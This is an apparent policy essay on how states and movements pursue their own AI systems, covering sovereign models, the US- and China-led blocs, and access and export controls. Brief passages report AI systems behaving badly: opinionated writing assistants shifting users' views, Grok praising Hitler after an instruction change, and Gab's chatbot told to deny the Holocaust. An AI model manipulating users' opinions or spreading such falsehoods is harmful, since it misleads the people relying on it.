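Two systems that share the same values are not necessarily one system in effect. Kant recalls a remark attributed to King Francis I of France, that he wanted the same thing as his rival, the Emperor Charles V. Each wanted Milan for himself. Similarly, a Chinese model that puts China's interests first and an American model that puts America's first could give identical answers to a questionnaire about loyalty, but they would be more likely to conflict than two models that disagreed about marriage.

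## Why states and political movements want AI systems of their own

If a French model and an American one give much the same advice, a French government that pays for its own must want something besides different answers. Usually it wants control. The argument that AI will fragment has four premises:

1. AI is becoming a main source of information and a main means of work.
2. Whoever controls an AI system can shape what it tells people, or withhold it.
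3. States and political movements will not leave that power with a rival.
4. They can afford an alternative.

The argument applies separately to each state or movement. If only five or six states meet all four conditions, there will be five or six independent systems, and everyone else will choose among them.

### Information, work and dependence on rivals

OpenAI claimed in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, so the first premise looks sound as it applies to information. As it applies to work, it is still mostly a forecast, because few executives report any effect of AI on their firms. But people also relied on Google's search engine, and most governments never tried to replace it. China, Russia and South Korea had strong search companies of their own, and nearly everyone else used an American one. The comparison is imperfect, because a search engine sends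 the reader to many publishers while a chatbot writes a single answer.

An experiment supports the claim that whoever controls an AI system can shape its users' opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. They wrote more in favour of that side, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had shifted towards it. But this was one short task on a subject many people have no firm view about, and people who use several chatbots can compare them.

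Governments can order companies to withhold AI models, and the companies bear the loss of money and trust that should otherwise make withholding rare. Anthropic, for example, suspended models in June 2026 after the United States introduced new export controls. In December, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026), European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen noted that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and called for investment where dependency is riskiest.

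Open weights protect a government against withholding, but not against the influence of whoever trained them.

Satellite navigation is a useful precedent for the third premise. The American GPS signal is free, and the United States is an ally of most of Europe, yet the European Union built its own system, Galileo. Russia and China also have global systems. Well over a hundred other countries have built no system and use whatever signals their phones receive. States evidently tolerate a good deal of dependence, especially on a friendly country or on several competing suppliers.

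Many governments also don't regard either AI power, the United States or China, as a rival. The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* cites Pew Research Center findings that people in middle-income countries increasingly trust China on AI. It also quotes Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who argue that alignment with the United States may be vital for Britain and Germany because they need American chips and data centres. They say such countries' access to advanced AI depends on "the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". A country can dislike this dependence and still prefer it to the alternatives it can afford.

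### What "sovereign" buys

The fourth premise attracts the most doubt. In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and so to keep control over them. He divides the AI stack into eight layers, including data, models, computing, energy, connectivity, education and cybersecurity, and thinks most countries cannot be self-sufficient in all of them. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, objects to the aim itself. He argues in Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) that "digital sovereignty" leads countries to duplicate one another's investments. Helberg represents the country that would sell to them, but the duplication is real. If fifty states each train a model on largely the same web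 pages, each pays for much the same result.

Governments mean different things by a model of their own, as four projects show. The table describes models released by early 2026.

| | SEA-LION, Singapore | BharatGen, India | Apertus, Switzerland | Mistral, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | AI Singapore, a national programme | Universities led by IIT Bombay | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | A private company |
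| Largest model, in parameters | 70 billion | 17 billion | 70 billion | 675 billion, of which 41 billion work on any one token |
| Starting point | Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen | From scratch | From scratch | From scratch |
| Languages | About a dozen used in South-East Asia | 22 Indian languages | More than 1,000 in the training data | Dozens |
| Money | S$70 million for the wider programme | About $110 million from India's AI mission | Public supercomputer time | €1.7 billion raised in September 2025 |
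| Known use | Base for Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian model | Demonstrations, including a voice assistant for farmers | Swisscom offers it to businesses | A chat assistant, banks, the French armed forces |

SEA-LION is closest to case (b), the national model fine-tuned from a foreign base. AI Singapore trained the first versions from scratch in 2023, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, then switched to further training foreign models, which was a sensible way to save resources. In this case, "sovereign" means being able to adapt a model to the region's languages and to change supplier. In November 2025, AI Singapore released a version built on Qwen after earlier ones built on Llama and Gemma, so no single foreign developer can end the project by withholding its next model. But if all of them stopped publishing weights, SEA-LION would become outdated along with its last base model.

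BharatGen's builders want public ownership and better coverage of languages that commercial developers neglect. They chose their training data themselves, whereas AI Singapore mostly inherits other developers' choices. But BharatGen's models have been small, and the national mission's budget of about $110 million must cover speech and image models as well as text. An Indian company that wants the best programming assistant will still buy a foreign one.

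In Switzerland, "sovereign" means that outsiders can inspect everything. The Apertus team published the model's weights, training code and methods, along with the means to reconstruct its data, which very few developers do. This openness strongly supports two parts of Belli's definition of sovereignty, understanding AI and regulating it, because a Swiss court or university could trace a strange answer back to the texts behind it.

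The size of the training run can be estimated. A standard rule allows six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of training text. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so the run needed about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is nearly a third of the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that ChinaTalk estimates for the largest Chinese runs. If each chip sustained about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run took a little over five million chip-hours. At $2 or $3 an hour, that would cost between $10 million and $16 million, which many states could afford. The figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and the supercomputer itself. When the model was released in September 2025, it performed roughly as well as open models that Meta had published in 2024.

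Mistral is the only one of the four that tries to compete near the frontier, and it has needed far more money. According to The Korea Times, its latest model outperforms some advanced Chinese ones. For France, a "sovereign" supplier is one that is subject to French law and has French managers whom a ministry can summon. The state doesn't run the company. American investors own part of it, and its largest shareholder from the 2025 round is ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines.

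All four teams have trained on chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, so none of them is sovereign in chips. Use is harder to judge than size, because download counts include researchers who tried a model once, and a chat assistant's user figures don't measure how many people would miss it.

The fourth premise therefore holds only for some purposes. An AI school tutor that can use Khmer or explain the Swiss constitution doesn't need to match the best model in the world, so a state worried about influence can afford an adequate alternative. The same model is a useful fallback if a foreign service disappears, but it won't help much against an enemy whose hackers use a frontier system. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, suggested to The Korea Times that perhaps only the United States and China can build the very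 large models.

States can each spend less by sharing the cost of building AI. In early December, the French and Dutch governments gathered eight large companies in Paris, including Airbus, Siemens, ASML and Mistral. According to ABC Color's *Europa se fija 5 proyectos de acelerón tecnológico* (2026), they signed a declaration calling for European frontier models and a European cloud provider able to compete with American and Chinese ones. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News. A shared European model would be easier to pay for than one for each country and would give states some of the control they want, but Finns and Greeks would have to agree on whose values it carries.

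A foreign patron can also pay for a country's AI projects. AidData, an American research lab cited by The Korea Times, has found Chinese government grants and loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. A country that gets an alternative AI system this way trades one dependence for another, but the trade may still be worth making if the two patrons compete.

### Division inside one country

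The same argument applies on a smaller scale to political movements within a country. American conservatives may object more to an American AI with progressive leanings than to a foreign one. Blocking foreign systems wouldn't keep it out, but conservatives can change which AI systems their government buys.

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means accurate answers, with uncertainty stated where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means that the developer must not deliberately build partisan judgements into the model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. New contracts must make a supplier pay for removing its model if the agency cancels for a violation. Suppliers can meet part of the requirement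 by disclosing their system instructions or evaluations.

Some of the complaints behind both principles were fair. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of Vikings and popes, and Google apologised for the historical errors. The principles sound unobjectionable, but the order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models must not favour, and treats several contested ideas about race and sex as distortions. A progressive administration could also require "ideological neutrality" but list different ideas as dogma.

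The order covers government purchases, whereas the Chinese rule on "core socialist values" covers services offered to the public. The order could still affect ordinary users. The Defense Department had announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer, and a developer may find it simpler to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain a separate one for officials.

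Other people have tried to build politically distinct models. Elon Musk founded xAI after complaining that ChatGPT was too "woke", and promotes its chatbot, Grok, as truth-seeking. In spring 2025, however, readers saw little difference in political slant between xAI's models and OpenAI's. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed about 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents from both parties thought that nearly all the models leaned left. They rated OpenAI's models the most left-leaning and xAI's the second most. These ratings measure readers' perceptions, so a balanced answer would count as left-leaning if most readers found it liberal.

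Grok's political answers then changed as xAI revised its system instructions. In September 2025 the New York Times published an analysis of its answers to 41 political questions under successive versions of those instructions. By 11 July of that year, the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. A few days earlier, Grok had praised Hitler in public posts, soon after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI withdrew that instruction and apologised. Models sold as politically different can therefore really differ, at least in part, but the difference may come only from their system instructions.

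A movement without Musk's money has cheaper options. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to give right-leaning answers for less than $300 in computing costs. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, launched a chatbot called Arya in 2024. Wired magazine found that Gab had instructed Arya, in its system prompt, to believe that the Holocaust narrative was exaggerated and that climate change was a scam. Most movements mainly fear AI's influence, so a modified copy of someone else's model suits them better than it suits a state.

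Such copies are inexpensive, but they can leave a movement dependent on the company that supplies the original model. Rozado's model ran on OpenAI's service. In January 2024 OpenAI retired the GPT-3 models underneath it, and every version that customers had fine-tuned from them stopped working. A movement that wants to keep its model has to start from open weights and find a company willing to host it.

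### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Most governments will get much of their AI from abroad, whatever they build at home, so it matters which foreign suppliers they can use. The United States and China have each organised a group of partner countries around their own answer to that question. The groups do different things, and the texts that countries have signed are easy to confuse.

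| | Date | Signatories | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 26 by November 2026 | Supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres | Non-binding declaration |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 countries and regions | Cooperation on research, computing, energy and minerals | Joint statement |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | July 2026 | 29 founders, 37 or 38 by November | Governance, technical standards and help for developing countries | Agreement that creates an organisation |
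| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Protection of sensitive technologies and infrastructure | Non-binding declaration |

The *Pax Silica Declaration* opens by calling a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". Its members include countries that supply things the United States needs for AI. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* lists Japan's chipmaking equipment, South Korea's memory chips and Australia's minerals.

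In November 2026 ten members, among them Britain, India, Israel, Qatar and Singapore, went further in the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to safeguard "sensitive technologies", according to the full text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). These include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage, but the members didn't define a hostile actor. They also proposed five working groups, on subjects from supply chains to security. The declaration allocates no money and divides no production among the signatories, according to Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"*.

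China's organisation has a more formal legal structure but a less specific purpose. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be an independent, Shanghai-based intergovernmental body that promotes international cooperation and the global governance of AI. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries among the founders. Membership has since grown. The Standard counts 37 countries, while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said 38, according to Mchunu (2026), in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*.

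Trade, minerals and security explain the membership of these two groups better than shared culture or values do. Israel and Qatar both belong to Pax Silica, as do India and Britain, while Catholic Brazil and mostly Muslim Indonesia have joined Russia in WAICO. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica, but Malaysia, which shares much of its culture and was part of the same country for two years, helped to found WAICO.

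The lists are also a poor guide to whose AI people use. The Korea Times reports that in September the Saudi company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese open model, though Saudi Arabia also has a deal for Nvidia's chips. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, told the paper that Japan won't reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". Singapore joined Pax Silica a month after releasing the version of SEA-LION built on Qwen.

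### The pressure to choose

In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to Outlook India, the drafters warned that countries could not combine membership of Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes another line, which describes signing the declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". The letter was only a draft, but the State Department has also told reporters that countries can't be trusted partners while substantively engaging in initiatives with a competing vision.

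The American case has some force, because a partner that learns how its allies protect their chips or models could pass that knowledge on, and nobody can easily check whether it has. The case is weaker against a country that joins WAICO to discuss technical standards, which requires no American secrets. China has also applied pressure. *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*, in The Straits Times, cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese officials offered South-East Asian governments "exclusive privileges" in return for backing their plan.

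As of August, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups. Its AI minister went to Washington in June and to Shanghai three weeks later. The country has critical minerals and cheap electricity. The Korea Times reports an investment deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia and a record $2.8 billion of Chinese direct investment in 2025. Former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova told the paper that "everyone is hedging."

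A simple calculation shows when hedging pays. Let *u* be what a country gains from the American group, *c* what it gains from the Chinese one, and *q* the chance that the United States expels it for joining both. Belonging to both is better than belonging only to the American group if

*c* > *q* × *u*.

If the American group is worth four times as much as the Chinese one, a country should hedge as long as it thinks the chance of expulsion is below 25 per cent. An American ultimatum works by raising that chance. Kazakhstan's scarce minerals lower it, because expelling the country would also hurt the United States. The Chinese group's value here includes only what membership adds, which may be little, since anyone can download Chinese open models without joining.

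On these terms Singapore has good reason to wait. It has more to lose than most from expulsion because American companies are investing there and Anthropic is setting up an office. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, told Parliament on 9 September that the government was considering an invitation to join WAICO alongside its other engagements with China. In November Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, and days later its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, met Chinese leaders and promoted practical cooperation on AI in healthcare and manufacturing, as The Standard reports. Singapore is also looking for a forum that neither the United States nor China controls. In September its foreign minister proposed a United Nations convention on AI safeguards, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*.

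The EU joined the American group on 25 June, when the Commission signed for all member states (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). France had objected that the initiative would "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in the Chinese state-run Global Times (Tao, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, 2026). Before the San Francisco meeting, EU countries complained about vague definitions, risks to their freedom to regulate and the word "superintelligence", according to Euronews (*Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026). The American government now uses "superintelligence" for all AI, and the final text has a footnote explaining that some participants read it as "artificial intelligence".

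The EU was not among the ten signatories on 15 November. Key4biz, citing La Repubblica, expected it to sign within days, together with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. China had meanwhile invited the Commission to join WAICO, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, citing the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. No EU country was among WAICO's founders. When European leaders met in Paris in December, Emmanuel Macron told them that Europe had no alternative but to build faster itself.

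## How access controls and firewalls separate AI ecosystems

Singapore can sign an American declaration, consider joining a Chinese organisation and go on using both countries' models, because neither blocks access to them. Access controls do, by keeping foreign AI out or domestic AI in. They act on different layers of the AI stack: chips, model weights, the online service or the content of a model's answers.

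| Control | Direction | Layer | Test | Who applies it | Result of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's network filter | Keeps out | Online service | Address or name of the site | Network operators, on state orders | The site doesn't load |
| China's registration of public AI services | Keeps out | Content and weights | Training data, sample answers, base model | The provider, then the internet regulator | No public launch |
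| Restrictions on DeepSeek | Keeps out | Online service | Handling of personal data, or whose device it is | Privacy regulators and government IT offices | The app leaves the store or the device |
| Region and ownership blocks | Keeps in | Online service | Customer's location or owner | The AI company | No account |
| Staged release | Keeps in | Online service | Customer's identity and purpose | The AI company | No access to that model |
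| US chip controls | Keeps in | Chips | Chip's power, destination, customer's owner | The seller, then the Commerce Department | No shipment |
| US order of June 2026 | Keeps in | Online service | User's nationality | The AI company, on state orders | No access to that model |
| China's draft of October 2026 | Keeps in | Weights | Model's size, training or rank, and how foreigners would get it | The exporter, then the commerce ministry | No transfer |

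In most rows, a private company applies the test first, and the state steps in if the company gets it wrong. Companies therefore tend to refuse doubtful cases, because they are held responsible for mistakes and get little credit for correct approvals.

### How China keeps foreign AI out

China's Great Firewall filters traffic between Chinese networks and the rest of the world. When someone in Shanghai enters the address of a foreign chatbot, their computer asks a name server for the site's numerical address, and the filter can send back a false answer. If the computer already has the correct numerical address, the filter can discard the traffic. It can also read the site's name, which is usually unencrypted, in the opening message of an encrypted connection, then send forged messages that make both ends close the connection. The user sees an error page that doesn't explain the block, and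 has nobody to appeal to.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, and China's internet filter blocks them as well. Since 2023, the filter has also blocked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights. This only partly keeps foreign weights out, because Alibaba runs a similar site inside China with copies of many of the same models.

A foreign company that wanted to operate openly in China would have to meet the content rules. Seven agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023, and the rules took effect that August. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate material that incites people to subvert state power, among many other restrictions. The final text was milder than the April draft. It covers only services offered to the public in mainland China, which excludes research and a company's internal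 tools. It also requires providers to take effective steps towards accuracy, whereas the draft required output to be true. When a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator tells network operators to deal with it by technical means, such as the filter.

Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means most public chatbots, must also pass a security assessment and register before launch. The provider tests itself and applies to the provincial office of the internet regulator, and the national office makes the final decision. For the self-test, a technical document of February 2024 called for a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. In a sample of at least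 300 questions from each bank, the model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer had to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes, so a provider could not pass by refusing everything political.

Under the same document, providers who build on someone else's base model had to use one that the regulator had already registered. The content rule therefore also acts as a barrier to foreign models, even though anyone can download their weights. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered. Apple offers ChatGPT on its phones elsewhere but looked for a Chinese partner for its phones in China. Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that Apple had chosen his company.

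China has also begun to keep out some foreign chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. This is surprising because Chinese developers are short of computing power, and it makes sense mainly as a way to guarantee customers for domestic chipmakers.

### How other countries restrict DeepSeek

Democracies have nothing on this scale, but several restricted DeepSeek within weeks of its R1 model becoming famous in January 2025, using two kinds of existing rules.

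Some governments have restricted foreign AI services under privacy law. Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek on 30 January 2025 to stop processing Italians' data, after the company told the authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February after the privacy regulator raised concerns. The regulator later found that the company had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance subsidiary without their consent. Downloads resumed at the end of April, once DeepSeek had changed its privacy terms. The company could not have returned so easily under a Chinese-style firewall, because the objection would have been to the content of the model's answers.

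Governments also used their power over their own equipment to restrict access. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices on 4 February 2025, though Australians could still install the app on personal devices. Taiwan told its public agencies not to use DeepSeek's products.

These measures barely affected the weights. Microsoft offered R1 on its own cloud that January, and in May its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that Microsoft's employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app. These positions are consistent because the app sends users' words to a company in China, while weights running in an American data centre send nothing there. The weights still have any biases and weaknesses the developer left in them, which a privacy regulator has no particular reason to examine.

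### How companies choose their users

OpenAI had never listed mainland China or Hong Kong as supported places, but many developers there used its models through the API anyway. In June 2024 the company warned them that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. A company can infer a customer's location from the network address, the phone number given at registration and the country of the payment card, but a determined customer can fake all three. After the block, eligible Chinese businesses could still legally buy access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud.

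In September 2025, Anthropic changed its test for access from where a customer is to who owns it. It barred organisations more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in unsupported places such as China, wherever those organisations operate. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group can therefore fail the test even if it has a real office, phone number and bank in Singapore. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel such firms to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to train competing ones. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of that size suggests the rule is more than symbolic, although Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping rivals from distilling its models.

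Ownership is a better guide to who will benefit from a model than location is, but it takes more work to check. A provider can see a customer's network address as soon as the customer connects, but a lawyer may need days to trace a chain of holding companies.

Staged release is narrower still. The company admits only customers it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026 under what Shivam identifies as Project Glasswing. Anthropic restricted access more because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws than to keep out a particular country. Still, when one company chooses who can use a powerful hacking tool, a bank or power utility it doesn't know well is likely to wait longer for the same protection.

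### Chips: from owning to renting

The United States started with hardware, the layer of AI that it could most easily count. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The restrictions can cover even chips made in Taiwan, because American export law applies to foreign products made with certain American technology. Sellers without a licence risk heavy fines, and people who deliberately break the rules risk prison.

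The 2022 rule caught a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made versions for China with slower links. The department removed that opening in October 2023 by relying mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is

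989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

A Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Malaysia, but a further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts this kind of remote access. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), sellers need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. An H100 is rated at 15,800 TPP, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives the limit as roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is consistent with a newer model rated at about 36,000 TPP.

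That is plenty of computing power for running a business but very little for training a flagship model. With each chip sustaining 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 760 chips would take about two and a half years to complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the size of China's largest so far.

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chipmakers must all investigate who owns or controls their customers. Lin reports that some operators that already serve Chinese companies must obtain permission by 17 February 2027, and that the department will decide case by case. Those that don't obtain it face restrictions on the chips they can buy in future. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion,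 though American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Singapore is on the list even though it is a member of Pax Silica. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security".

The chip controls now cover who uses the chips as well as who possesses them. An exporter can inspect a shipment once, but someone has to keep monitoring a rented machine because its user can change every hour.

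### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department extended its controls to the models themselves. It ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models, Fable 5, which was for the general public, and Mythos 5, which was for cybersecurity professionals. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone, including Americans, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

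Location checks would not have helped, because a network address does not establish a user's nationality. A French student in Chicago, for example, has an American network address. American export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A laboratory with fifty employees can comply by checking their passports, but an online service would have had to collect and authenticate identity documents from every user overnight, before answering another question.

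The government said it was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern might misuse the models. That is a serious worry about a system that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, but it doesn't explain why a hospital in Canada had to lose a general-purpose model. The order was also poorly suited to the threat, since an intelligence service can recruit an American or borrow an American's account more easily than almost anyone else.

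The department lifted the controls after about 18 days. Fable returned with new safeguards, but in early July Mythos was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations. The order had therefore changed the product as well as interrupting the service. Foreign customers also learned that they could lose access to an American model on a day's notice, for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

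### China's draft of October 2026

By then, China's commerce ministry was discussing controls with the country's own developers. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times that cites unnamed sources, officials met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June and early July. They reportedly discussed limiting both closed and open models, restricting who may fund AI start-ups, and treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as offences under national security law. A May discussion among Chinese legal experts, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, included a stricter proposal to bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or confine them to domestic use.

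A milder draft followed on 16 October. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, from the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry, proposes adding 40 technologies to the national catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. Exporters could not send the prohibited technologies abroad and would need a licence for the restricted ones.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. The prohibited ones include tools that write and disguise malicious code to attack critical systems, and large models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category of data. The restricted ones include designs for certain AI chips, methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and high-performing systems that translate Chinese and the languages of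 China's ethnic minorities. Under the translation entry, the developer of a good Uyghur or Tibetan translation system built in China could need a licence to send the technology abroad, where many speakers of those languages also live.

For frontier models, the draft restricts the core technology, meaning the weights, source code, architecture and training methods, of any model that meets one of three conditions:

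- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten.

The size condition matters most for now. ChinaTalk (2026) notes that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October. One reason is that many large Chinese models use only part of their network for each token. The Qwen3.8 model whose name gives it 2.4 trillion parameters and 95 billion active ones is well over the size limit. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, however, Alibaba would have to train such a model on

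10²⁶ / (6 × 9.5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.75 × 10¹⁴ tokens

before it met the first condition. That is 175 trillion tokens, nearly 12 times as many as the Swiss team used for Apertus.

Developers can avoid the size limit by building smaller models. Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5 would have about three trillion parameters and be covered. But in late November the company released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion, which it claims can match models of two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that claim is true, the draft could cover GLM-5.4 only through its ranking condition. That condition is also the vaguest, because the ranking can be based on overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or the number of calls a model receives worldwide, and the draft names no organisation to do it. A cheap,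 popular model could qualify without being especially capable, and a model could move in or out of the top ten between the signing of a contract and delivery.

A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, points out in a November 2026 commentary that this control can apply to a model even if none of the original data leaves China. The draft exempts a model if the important data were already lawfully public, or if they made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training material and the developer meets several other conditions.

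### Five ways to take one model abroad

Whether a developer needs a licence for a restricted model also depends on how foreigners would get it. The ministry's spokesman explained the proposed treatment when the draft appeared:

| Way of supplying the model | What foreigners receive | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Answers | Outside the controls |
| As a light version on a phone or laptop | A reduced model | Outside the controls |
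| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Answers, while the developer keeps the weights | An export, for which an automatic licence may be available |
| On the customer's own machines | The weights | An export that needs a licence |
| By publishing the weights | The weights, for everybody | An export with an automatic licence |

Technology that is already public stays outside the controls, so the draft would not affect a copy of Qwen that an Indian company downloaded last year. Its treatment of new open models seems contradictory, because a developer would need an ordinary licence to give restricted weights to one foreign bank but could get an automatic one to release them to the whole world. The ministry says it wants to encourage open development, and open models have won Chinese companies many foreign users, so the leniency may be sincere. But a developer would still have to file for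 the automatic licence before publishing. The government can't recall open weights, but it would know about a release in advance and could later change the procedure to allow refusals. Shivam quotes Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who told the South China Morning Post that it was still unclear what the fast procedure would mean in practice.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters of any listed technology have had to register before they transfer its ownership abroad, license it for use abroad or let its owner come under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases, and the duty also covers exports that were already under way. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. On the form, they must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. Registration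 is not a licence, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress, and does not commit the ministry to anything.

Changes of control are on the list because of cases like Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore. China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind the purchase in April 2026. ChinaTalk expects that under the new rules the government could block a similar sale on export-control grounds, and that moving to Singapore would no longer prevent this.

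The first companies complied within a week. The Business Times used the word "approval" in its headline, *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), but the state-media post it quotes describes a completed registration and procedures for open release and overseas use. MiniMax confirmed only that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

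Comments closed on 15 November, but judging from Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the final catalogue does not seem to have appeared by early December. The interim registration has no fixed end date and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, so the ministry can keep collecting information while it decides. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, calls the revision routine. China has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, but ChinaTalk found no earlier revision that came with an interim registration.

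### Cutting off use and restricting possession

The American order stopped foreigners from using two models whose weights they had never held. The Chinese draft would let foreigners keep using China's best models but restrict who may hold the weights. The two measures are not entirely comparable, since the order was an emergency measure against one company and the draft is a general rule that hasn't taken effect.

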